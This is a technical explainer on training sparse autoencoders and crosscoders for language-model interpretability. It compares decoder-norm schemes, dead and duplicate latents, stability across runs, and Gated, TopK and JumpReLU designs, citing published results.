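The data can matter more than the training method. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares identical SAEs on GPT-2, a language model, and AlphaFold3, a protein structure predictor. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3. The paper traces the deaths to a few dimensions with extreme values, which move the average activation far from zero. A latent whose encoder row points away from that average can then be inactive on every input before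 training begins.

Subtracting a good estimate of the average from the encoder's input would prevent this. The October 2023 setup did so from the start, but the April 2024 recipe doesn't, which could make it more vulnerable when the data has a large offset.

On other data, it may help not to subtract the decoder bias from the encoder's input. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, some neurons were only weakly active across the whole dataset, and the subtraction gave them a nearly constant nonzero value in the encoder's input. According to Anthropic, training used the weights on these neurons as an additional negative bias, so it could make a latent fire less by changing either the latent's own bias or these weights. The net effect of removing the subtraction probably depends on the model and layer.

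In January 2025, Anthropic kept the decoder norm in its sparsity penalty but added two measures against dead latents. The first uses a sample of the data to set each encoder bias so that, with m latents, every latent initially fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, or about 1% for a million latents. The second is a small additional penalty on latents that don't fire, which the team found extremely helpful. Unlike the norm-weighted penalty, this term gives those latents a gradient, so it can revive dead latents as well as prevent others from dying.

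## Feature quality, duplicate latents and stability

A latent can fire without being useful. Researchers measure SAE quality in at least four ways, and an SAE can do well on one and badly on another. The simplest measure is the training loss. The second is how well the SAE reconstructs its input at a given L0. The third is the interpretability of single latents, meaning whether a short description predicts when a latent fires. The fourth is stability, or how many of the same latents reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random initialization. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends keeping such measures separate.

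The two norm schemes have the same minima, so any difference in quality must come from where training ends up. A fair comparison requires folding the SAEs first, because some tests depend on column length. One is sparse probing, from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs. It selects the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without some concept, then measures how well a simple classifier can detect the concept from those latents alone. In an unfolded SAE with free column lengths, a latent with a column of length 0.1 has activations ten times as large as its contributions, which makes the test unduly likely to select it. Automated interpretability is less sensitive to column length, because folding doesn't change which texts activate a latent. In this test, a language model describes a latent from examples that activate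 it, then predicts from the description which new texts will activate it.

### The April 2024 results

Anthropic reported that loss fell steadily as the number of latents increased, up to several million, for language models of various sizes and for both MLP activations and the residual stream. The update also gives results for small models, all from autoencoders with 131,072 latents trained for 200,000 steps with the norm-weighted penalty. The table shows five of the nine runs.

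| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Cross-entropy loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

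Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the language model predicts the next token. The share of loss recovered is usually defined as 100% if replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions doesn't raise the loss, and 0% if it raises the loss as much as replacing them with zeros. On the residual stream, raising λ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active latents by about 90% and the share of loss recovered by 12 percentage points.

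These are reasonable results, but the table has no unit-norm SAE to compare them with.

Anthropic also tuned its recipe to lower the loss, though it did not regard loss as the ultimate objective. A companion note on scaling laws in the same update describes loss as a helpful but imperfect proxy for the usefulness of latents, one that may break down at sufficient scale. Losses at different values of λ are not comparable, so the team ultimately chose λ based on which latents were most useful for later analysis.

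Karvonen and colleagues' results partly support this caution. They trained over 200 SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more of the cross-entropy loss and had more interpretable latents, but most types of SAE did worse on two other tests as they grew. One measures absorption, in which a latent for a general concept, such as words starting with S, fails to fire on some examples because more specific latents fire instead. The other, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an unwanted cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. Researchers then switch off a few latents linked to that cue and see whether the classifier improves. A loss that keeps falling up to millions of latents therefore doesn't rule out worse results on both tests.

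SAEBench can't show which norm scheme is better because it has only one entry for ReLU SAEs. That entry cites Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, although the paper's background section describes the standard SAE as having normalised decoder columns and a plain L1 penalty. No published study appears to compare the two schemes on SAEBench or on automated interpretability.

Comparing reconstruction at equal L0 would also need some care. Anthropic found cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. L0 can change this much at almost the same loss because several latents can share one contribution without increasing the L1 penalty.

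### Why duplicates cost nothing

A latent with activation f and decoder column d can be split into two latents that both have the column d. One copy has the original encoder row and bias multiplied by 0.3, and the other has them multiplied by 0.7. Their activations are 0.3f and 0.7f, so together they still add fd to the reconstruction.

When a latent with activation f and decoder column d is split into two copies with the same column and activations 0.3f and 0.7f, neither penalty changes. With unit-norm columns, the plain L1 penalty is λ(0.3f + 0.7f) = λf. The norm-weighted penalty is λ(0.3f‖d‖ + 0.7f‖d‖) = λf‖d‖. Any other division of the activation gives the same result. Only L0 changes, increasing by one whenever the latent fires.

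So neither scheme prevents duplicates, even at the lowest possible loss. An SAE at that loss may have an idle latent, for instance because the remaining concepts are too weak for the drop in error to outweigh the penalty. We can turn the idle latent into a copy of a live one, split the live latent's activation between the two, and get another SAE with the same loss. If there is still something useful to learn, a duplicate is wasteful, because the second latent could reduce the error elsewhere. But gradient descent may not find that improvement, because two latents with identical weights get identical gradients and so stay identical for the rest of training.

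Anthropic reported many nearly identical latents as one of the problems with its 2023 setup at large dictionary sizes. The old penalty gave no incentive for these duplicates, so changing the penalty does not remove one.

Resampling may explain the duplicate latents. If it picks an input for each dead latent independently from the pool of 819,200, two latents given the same input start out as exact copies. With 500,000 dead latents, a plausible number for a dictionary of a million, about a quarter of the new latents would repeat an earlier draw even if every input were equally likely. The preference for poorly reconstructed inputs would raise this share. The April 2024 recipe dropped resampling, which would have ended this source of duplicates under either norm scheme. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and the larger runs may have used a bigger pool.

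In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that sparsity discourages one kind of redundancy. If two latents have the same encoder row, and so fire together with the same activation, the SAE can merge them into one latent whose decoder column is the sum of their decoder columns. The reconstruction stays the same and the sparsity penalty falls.

A penalty that counts active latents favors merging two latents that fire together. Under the two schemes considered here, the pressure to merge weakens as their decoder columns become more aligned, and disappears if the columns point the same way. If both latents have activation f, the pair contributes f‖d_1‖ + f‖d_2‖ to the penalty, and the merged latent contributes f‖d_1 + d_2‖. For columns of length one, merging saves 29% of the pair's penalty if they are perpendicular, 8% if their cosine similarity is 0.7, and 0.25% if it is 0.99.

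Redundant latents can also have different encoders, so that latents with nearly the same decoder column fire on different inputs. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. For example, one latent might add the direction for colour in one kind of sentence and another might add it elsewhere. Only one of them is active at a time, so neither the L1 penalty nor L0 goes up. The SAE may reconstruct better, because two encoder rows can match a complicated pattern of activity more closely than one.

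Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE with 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M. One fires on definite articles and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, the latents fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but together only 7 times, and their decoder columns had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang then added vectors of equal length along each column at positions where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the model's score for the same target token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and changed the model's output in very similar ways. Switching off only one of these latents would miss part of what the direction does.

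Across more than 600 SAEs, redundancy was concentrated in the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as live latents did on average, counting any pair of columns with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (With free column lengths, this ranking requires folding first.)

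The top quarter was also slightly harder to interpret. A language model tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activate a latent, using only a description of the latent. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% by guessing. The gap is small, but it is a drawback for anyone who relies on the strongest latents to explain a model's behaviour.

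### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE recovers concepts that the language model uses, retraining it from a different random start should recover them again. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with their repeated runs on GPT-2. They count two latents as the same if the cosine similarity of their decoder columns is at least 0.7. A latent is *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%.

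In ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and unit-norm decoder columns, 81.0% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable at an L0 of 62. With a weaker penalty and an L0 of 91, 76.4% were stable and 0.6% unstable. TopK SAEs reconstructed better but were less stable. Runs can therefore agree closely under the unit-norm constraint, at least with 16,384 latents. All runs saw the same data in the same order, which probably increased their agreement.

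Latents that differ between runs can still reflect real structure in the activations. In the TopK SAEs, individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide a plane into directions and the one an SAE learns depends on its random initialization.

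Stability and interpretability are related but different. Stable latents had 4.5 times as many perfect automated interpretability scores as unstable ones, and their descriptions more often referred to phrases and less often to word fragments. But SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, could also get high interpretability scores. Most of their latents failed to reappear, so the problem was visible in the stability test but not in the interpretability scores.

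Loss is an even weaker guide to stability. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tracked SAEs on a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data, at which point SAEs trained from different starts agreed no better than random dictionaries. In TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, until the average cosine similarity between a latent and its best match in another run reached 0.73. Random dictionaries scored about 0.30, because with enough random columns, one will be somewhat similar to any given latent by chance.

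The choice of norm scheme might affect feature quality by changing how decoder columns reach their final directions. Two training runs can have the same loss while the columns of one are still turning. Short columns with unconstrained norms can turn faster than unit-norm columns, so they could settle sooner or keep changing direction more. Measuring agreement between runs at several points in training under both schemes could show a difference that a comparison of final losses might not.

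### Fixing the inner product of encoder and decoder

Brzozowski and Chung look for good latents in the relation between a latent's two vectors. They define the *alignment score* of latent i as

a_i = w_i · d_i,

the inner product of its encoder row and its decoder column. Rescaling leaves the score alone, because (c w_i) · (d_i/c) = w_i · d_i. We can therefore compare scores between unit-norm SAEs and SAEs with free column lengths without folding either.

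If we ignore the biases, a latent perfectly reconstructs an input that is t times its decoder column only if its score is one. The encoder computes t(w_i · d_i) for this input, and the result must equal t. With a score near zero, the latent would hardly respond to the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

In the trained SAEs that Brzozowski and Chung examined, scores clustered near 0 and 1. In a set of ReLU SAEs on Pythia, the score correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched its nearest counterpart in a larger SAE, and at 0.32 with automated interpretability. The score therefore accounts for only about 10% of the variation in interpretability, so a good score is at most a weak sign that a person could understand the latent.

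Their method, aligned training, forces every score to be one. Each latent has a free vector v_i in place of an encoder row, and the encoder row is

w_i = v_i + ((1 − v_i · d_i)/‖d_i‖²) d_i.

The added term shifts v_i along the decoder column d_i so that the result, w_i, has an inner product of one with d_i. It doesn't change the part of v_i that is perpendicular to d_i. For example, if d_i = (0, 2) and v_i = (3, 1), their inner product is 2. The factor in front of d_i is then (1 − 2)/4 = −0.25, so w_i = (3, 0.5) and w_i · d_i = 1.

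The rule is much looser than tying the encoder to the decoder. In a folded SAE, it requires the encoder row's component along the decoder column to have length one, but the row can still point well away from the column. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, for instance, the row has length 2. The encoder can therefore still reduce crosstalk between similar latents, which tied weights prevent.

In Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, aligned training gave better reconstruction than standard training for both language models, all three dictionary sizes and all four values of λ. Reconstruction also improved in a run on Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents and ten times as much data. Aligned training also nearly eliminated dead latents and increased agreement between runs. Part of the increase in agreement may come from having fewer dead latents, because the measure averages over every latent, including dead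 ones, whose columns are unlikely to match any in another run.

There is less evidence that the latents are more useful. From SAEBench's tests beyond reconstruction, Brzozowski and Chung report results on spurious correlation removal. Aligned SAEs did better on Pythia 160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, standard training did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and above that aligned training did better by a margin that grew with L0. They suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective, but the Gemma result points the other way, because an SAE with a higher L0 is less selective. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks, and over much of that range the Gemma SAEs gained little or nothing from alignment. Brzozowski and Chung report no automated interpretability scores for the aligned SAEs themselves, so we don't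 know whether forcing a bad latent's score to one makes it a good latent.

### Penalising the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* penalizes the weights to try to improve stability, mainly with an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder weights. When every decoder column has length one, the decoder's share of this penalty is constant, so only the encoder's share affects training.

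The L2 penalty on the encoder also encourages alignment. The squared length of an encoder row is the sum of the squared lengths of two parts, one along the decoder column and one perpendicular to it. If the latent needs the first part to reconstruct its concept, shrinking the perpendicular part is the least harmful way to shorten the row, and this turns the row towards the column. Aligned training does not constrain the perpendicular part. The L2 penalty also shortens the whole row, and a latent that contributes too little to reconstruction to offset its penalty can collapse to zero.

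In TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M with the L2 penalty, a cluster of latents had encoder rows and decoder columns that pointed in nearly the same direction, and most of the other latents collapsed. At k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived.

The surviving latents were far more reproducible. The study counts a latent as shared between runs only if its encoder row and decoder column both have cosine similarities above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the other run. The shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. The absolute gain is smaller, from fewer than about 330 of 16,384 latents to roughly 600 of 1,699. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar ones, but it did not train one to check.

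Steering also succeeded more often with the weight penalty (13.0%) than without it (6.3%). The experiment added 5 times a latent's decoder column to the model's activations during text generation, and another language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's concept. All columns had length one, so the added vectors were all the same length.

This comparison excludes latents for which the language model could not write a valid description. These made up 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE and none of the 300 from the other. If steering had failed for all 115, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%, hardly better than the other's 6.3%. The average interpretability score was about the same in both SAEs.

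The study's experiments on images of handwritten digits come closest to a test of the norm rules. They use 1,568 latents and an L1 penalty on the activations. The table gives the agreement among three runs, with and without the L2 weight penalty.

| Initialisation and decoder | Weight penalty | Average best cosine similarity | Latents with a match above 0.7 | Live latents shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
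| Untied, free lengths | None | 0.24 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Tied, unit norm | None | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Untied, free lengths | L2 | 0.51 | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Tied, unit norm | L2 | 0.39 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

Measured stability depends heavily on the metric. Adding the L2 penalty to the unit-norm SAEs multiplied the proportion of shared latents by 13, but the average best cosine similarity fell, presumably because the average includes collapsed latents.

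The first two rows differ in both the unit-norm constraint and the initialisation. The share of latents with a close match is 48.3% with the constraint and 3.6% without it, but tying the encoder to the decoder at the start could account for much of that difference. The SAEs in the first row had free column lengths and a plain L1 penalty, so training could lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. They show what can happen when neither a constraint nor the penalty controls column length. The experiment did not include an SAE with the norm-weighted penalty.

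## Decoder norms in Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and in crosscoders

Whether an SAE needs a constraint on its decoder column norms depends on how it enforces sparsity. An SAE with a plain L1 penalty needs one, because otherwise it can lower the penalty by shrinking its latent activations and scaling up the decoder columns to compensate. Many newer SAEs use a different penalty or none at all, and some of them gain nothing from this rescaling. Column norms can still matter in these SAEs because they can affect which latents fire and how well training works.

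### Gated SAEs

The Gated SAE, which decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly, computes a gate and a magnitude for each latent:

gate_i = w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i

magnitude_i = ReLU(s_i w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i′)

The activation f_i equals the magnitude if the gate is positive and zero otherwise. The gate and the magnitude use the same encoder row w_i, and s_i is a learned positive number that lets them differ in scale.

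A count of open gates would give no gradient, so the sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the positive gate values, which is still an L1 penalty. To train the right gates to open, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add an auxiliary term, the squared error of a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as activations. This reconstruction uses a *frozen* copy of the decoder, which always has the decoder's current weights but sends no gradient back to them. In the earlier one-latent example with λ = 1, the gate value settles at 0.5 and the magnitude at 1, so shrinkage affects only the gate.

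Without a constraint on decoder norms, a Gated SAE can still lower its sparsity penalty by rescaling its weights. Multiplying w_i, b_i and b_i′ by 0.01 and the decoder column by 100 divides the latent's contribution to the penalty by 100, but the gate opens on the same inputs and both reconstructions stay the same. To prevent this, the original Gated SAEs kept every decoder column at length one.

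Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also trained a version in *Jumping Ahead* with the norm-weighted penalty, which multiplies each positive gate value by the length of its decoder column. Shrinking the gate values and lengthening the columns to compensate then no longer lowers the penalty, so no norm constraint is needed, but the auxiliary term's copy of the decoder can no longer be frozen. At the optimum, the penalty pushes the gate value down exactly as hard as the auxiliary term pushes it up. The penalty also pushes the decoder column to get shorter, and the auxiliary term can't counter this if its decoder is frozen. The column then keeps getting shorter while the encoder grows to compensate, which is the reverse of the original drift.

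To restore the balance, one can either unfreeze the decoder in the auxiliary term, as *Jumping Ahead* does, or keep it frozen there and also freeze the column lengths in the penalty. The developers found that both worked about equally well, and clearly better than freezing the decoder in only one of the two terms.

Their experiment is apparently the closest thing to a published test of the two norm schemes. It used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens. Both versions of the Gated SAE had the same learning rate, batch size and λ warm-up, and both started with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. At a given L0, they reconstructed the model's activations about equally well. In the developers' earlier tests, the norm-weighted version had been marginally worse. Neither result is evidence that the norm-weighted penalty by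 itself improves reconstruction, at least in Gated SAEs.

The difference in dead latents was larger. Even with resampling, about 40% of the unit-norm version's latents at layer 20 were dead, meaning they fired on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that the norm-weighted version didn't need resampling to avoid dead latents. But its columns also started at length 0.1 instead of 1, and its auxiliary term trained the decoder, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes prevented dead latents. The unit-norm constraint is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs in the same study also had unit-norm columns and had few dead latents without resampling.

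### TopK SAEs

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each input and has no sparsity penalty that longer decoder columns could reduce. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* therefore calls normalising the columns optional. It normalises them anyway because this slightly lowered the error in a test on GPT-2 with about 131,000 latents and k = 32.

The improvement must come from training. A TopK SAE trained without the constraint can still have unit-norm columns, so removing the constraint can't raise the lowest achievable error. The usual justification for the projection is also weaker here because, without a sparsity penalty, a column's average gradient is zero at the optimum, which leaves no radial gradient for Adam to distort. A more likely reason is that column length affects which latents TopK selects.

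Suppose k is 1 and two latents with perpendicular columns are competing to reconstruct an input, which is exactly the sum of their contributions.

| Latent | Activation | Column length | Contribution | Squared error if TopK keeps only this latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |

TopK keeps latent B because B has the larger activation, but keeping A would have made the error one sixteenth as large. If the decoder columns had length one, the activations of A and B would be 2 and 0.5, and TopK would keep A. Training with free column lengths can avoid such mistakes, but it then has to keep the scales of thousands of competing latents compatible.

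Folding leaves a ReLU SAE's outputs unchanged, but in this example it would make the SAE select A instead of B. An ordinary TopK SAE has a weaker rescaling symmetry than a ReLU SAE because, in general, only multiplying all the activations by the same factor preserves their order. Folding a TopK SAE whose decoder columns have unequal norms can therefore change its outputs, unless the SAE keeps ranking latents by their original activations.

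*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) solves this by ranking latents by f_i‖d_i‖, as does the OpenMOSS library setting described earlier. The selected latents keep their original activations f_i, which the decoder uses as usual. In the example, A now scores 2 and B scores 0.5. Rescaling a single latent no longer affects its rank, so one can safely fold the finished SAE, after which the ranking is the same as in ordinary TopK. If the decoder columns are perpendicular and the activations accurate, ranking by contribution minimises the error. When columns overlap, it can still choose badly because two large contributions may partly duplicate each other.

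Llama Scope contains 256 SAEs, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each, trained on every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With the new ranking, He and colleagues didn't have to normalise decoder columns or project gradients during training. They conjecture that projection adds noise to Adam's momentum and makes training less efficient. They report that dead latents were rarely a problem, even without an auxiliary loss to revive them. However, they tied the encoder to the decoder at the start and lowered k gradually over the first 10% of training, and either choice could have kept latents alive.

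Their starting column length is √(2n/m) for n entries and m latents, which is 0.5 for the smaller dictionaries and 0.25 for the larger ones. This matches the length calculated earlier for an initial reconstruction of the right overall size.

At the largest scales, the evidence for TopK comes mainly from SAEs with unit-norm decoder columns. In OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead, compared with about 65% in the largest Claude SAE, which used the norm-weighted penalty. This comparison can't isolate the effect of column length because the two SAEs differ in many other ways, including the language model and OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents.

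OpenAI's baselines also show that more than one scheme can give a low fraction of dead latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained its ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with unit-norm columns and resampling, and its ReLU SAEs on GPT-4 with the norm-weighted penalty and a warm-up of λ. It reports that these baselines generally had few dead latents, often no more than the TopK SAEs.

### Anthropic's replication of Gated and TopK SAEs

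In June 2024, Anthropic compared both designs with its standard L1-trained SAEs. The Gated SAEs had unconstrained decoder column norms, as in the April recipe, but the TopK SAEs didn't. Both started with tied weights. At a given L0, the two performed about equally well, with much lower reconstruction error than the standard SAEs. Anthropic got these results with less tuning effort and without the auxiliary loss that OpenAI used against dead latents.

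The designs differed more in how often their latents fired. The table shows how many latents fired on more than 1% and more than 0.1% of inputs.

| SAE | L0 | Latents above 1% | Latents above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

If some latents fire very often, an SAE may be achieving low error without finding interpretable concepts. With k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of inputs, and most of them seemed uninterpretable. In a TopK SAE with 256,000 latents and k = 20, the most frequent latents didn't seem to be a problem. Anthropic concluded that the better designs should be used at low L0, which is practical because their error is lower.

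The team also scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated how consistently each latent's top examples fitted a pattern and how complex the pattern was, and found no discernible difference between the designs. The raters didn't see the weakest activations, because these look different in Gated and TopK SAEs and would have revealed the design.

Automated interpretability scores for 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs agreed with the manual scores. The Gated SAE with λ = 5 and the TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE with λ = 10, which was sparser but had a far higher reconstruction error. Anthropic cautions that the task may have been easier for the Gated and TopK SAEs because they had fewer weak activations to predict.

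These results are good evidence that Gated and TopK SAEs improve on a standard L1 penalty. They are weaker evidence about the effect of constraining decoder column norms, since no two SAEs differed only in that respect. Still, a Gated SAE with unconstrained norms and a TopK SAE with constrained norms did about equally well, so neither treatment seems essential to the improvement.

### JumpReLU and the L0 penalty

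JumpReLU is an activation function with a separate threshold θ_i for each latent. If the encoder's output for a latent is above θ_i, the latent's activation equals that output, and otherwise it is zero. The threshold suppresses weak false alarms without the shrinkage that comes from lowering a ReLU's bias. (A Gated SAE with a shared encoder row is mathematically a JumpReLU SAE, though the training loss differs.)

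In *Jumping Ahead*, the penalty is λ times the number of active latents. Multiplying a latent's encoder row, bias and threshold by c and dividing its column by c changes neither this number nor the reconstruction. The loophole is therefore absent, and there is no shrinkage either. If a latent's column is perpendicular to the others, removing a contribution of size p raises the squared error by p² and lowers the penalty by λ. The best threshold is then the one for which

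θ_i‖d_i‖ = √λ.

With λ = 1, contributions below 1 disappear and larger ones keep their full size.

Column length affects how training finds the threshold. A tiny change in θ_i usually doesn't change which latents fire on a given input, so the loss has no useful gradient for it. But on average over the data, raising the threshold removes some borderline activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the effect from inputs whose encoder output falls within a narrow window around θ_i. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

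They set the width of this window to 0.001 for every latent, after scaling the data to a mean squared length of one. The window covers contributions within a range of 0.001 for a column of length 1, 0.01 for a column of length 10, and 0.0001 for a column of length 0.1. Two SAEs that compute the same function can therefore get threshold gradients of different quality, which is a reason to fix the column lengths even though the L0 penalty doesn't depend on them.

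In practice, the unit-norm constraint may have little effect. *Jumping Ahead* trained JumpReLU SAEs with unit-norm decoder columns, but notes that this wasn't strictly necessary and that later runs without the constraint had the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. At a given L0, the unit-norm JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than both versions of the Gated SAE and at least as well as TopK. Human raters found latents from the three designs similarly interpretable.

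### The norm-weighted tanh penalty

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combines JumpReLU with free column lengths. Instead of counting latents, it uses a tanh penalty, which the team had abandoned in 2024 because it made latents harder to interpret. The June replication had led the team to suspect that the frequent latents behind this problem were less harmful in large, very sparse SAEs. For an SAE, the new loss is

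‖x − x̂‖² + λ_S Σ tanh(4f_i‖d_i‖) + λ_P Σ ReLU(θ_i − f_i)‖d_i‖,

where the sums run over all latents. Anthropic suggests 20 as a default for λ_S and uses 0.000003 for λ_P.

Because the tanh term includes the column length, rescaling doesn't change it. For contributions above 1, the term is almost a count of active latents, since tanh(4) is 0.9993. With λ_S = 20, a latent with a perpendicular column lowers the loss only if its contribution is above about 4.5, the square root of 20. The slope of tanh is practically zero there, so there is almost no shrinkage.

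The last term, which Anthropic calls the *pre-act loss*, is the small penalty on silent latents mentioned earlier. The published formula uses the activation f_i, which is zero for a silent latent, so as written the term could only lower the latent's threshold and shorten its decoder column. Judging by the name, the formula should use the pre-activation, which is the encoder's output before JumpReLU. The term would then also raise the pre-activation towards the threshold on inputs where the latent doesn't fire.

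The decoder column's norm also makes this pre-activation term invariant to rescaling, provided the threshold scales with the encoder. The small λ_P may matter less for dead latents than for live ones, because under Adam a latent whose only gradient comes from this term can still move at nearly the full learning rate.

With this recipe, the starting column length also no longer depends on dictionary size. Columns start at a length of about 0.58, and the encoder rows start m/n times shorter.

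### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several activation vectors at once, taken from different layers of a model or from different models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* because a concept can persist through many layers, and separate SAEs would learn a new latent for it at each layer. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation f_i, computed from all the layers together, and a separate decoder column d_i^l for each layer l. The reconstruction of layer l is a bias plus the sum of f_i d_i^l over all latents.

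The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers, and the sparsity penalty adds up the column lengths:

λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i^1‖ + ‖d_i^2‖ + … + ‖d_i^L‖).

Crosscoders apply the norm-weighted penalty to every layer. A unit-norm constraint on every column would force each latent to contribute equally to every layer, when crosscoders are meant to let those contributions differ. Each latent has only one activation to rescale, so fixing the overall scale of its columns is enough to prevent rescaling. Rescaling changes all of a latent's columns by the same factor, so the ratios between their norms are meaningful even when the norms themselves aren't.

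Another option is to treat a latent's columns as a single long vector and weight the activation by the length of that vector instead of the sum of the column lengths. For columns of lengths 3 and 4, the sum is 7 and the combined length is 5. The choice matters when one column is close to zero. The sum penalizes each extra unit of length equally in every column, so even a short column must reduce the error enough to offset its penalty. With the combined length, a very short column adds almost nothing to the penalty when another column is long.

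The sum therefore favours latents confined to a few layers. It also makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments for these reasons, but noted that the combined length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and L0 across the whole model.

"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compares a crosscoder trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs, one for each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

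The column lengths then showed where each concept appears. Most latents had their longest column at one layer, with lengths often declining gradually in the layers before and after it. In another crosscoder, trained on the activations before and after one of the model's MLP layers, the latents fell into three clear groups by relative column length: those specific to the input, those specific to the output, and those shared by both. Such comparisons require activations of similar scale, since larger activations need longer columns. In the 18-layer experiment, Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately before training.

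A latent with a long decoder column for a layer contributes a lot to that layer's reconstruction, but the layer may do little to activate the latent. *fmxcoders*, a later study of crosscoders, found that decoder lengths in standard crosscoders were spread evenly across layers, although only one or two layers on average effectively drove each latent's activation. Judging a latent's location from its decoder alone can therefore make it look more spread across layers than it is.

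### False model-specific latents

Crosscoders can also compare two models, for example a base model and the chat model that a company made from it by further training. A latent with a long column for the chat model and almost none for the base model looks like a concept that the chat model acquired in this training. The usual measure is the relative norm difference,

Δ = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

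Δ is 0 if only the base column is nonzero, 0.5 if the columns are equally long, and 1 if only the chat column is nonzero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9 and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The paper shows that the L1 penalty can make a latent look chat-only when the base model has the concept too.

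One cause is ordinary shrinkage, which in a crosscoder acts on each model separately. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model whenever it is present, and λ is 1. The best chat contribution is then 1.5. The table shows what happens for different strengths in the base model, assuming no other latent helps represent the concept.

| Strength in base model | Δ without shrinkage | Base contribution after shrinkage | Δ after shrinkage |
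|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the base model represents the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength, but the base column is exactly zero. Minder and colleagues call this *Complete Shrinkage*. In an ordinary SAE, a latent this weak would stop activating. In a crosscoder, the latent stays active because of the chat model, so the zero base column looks like a difference between the models.

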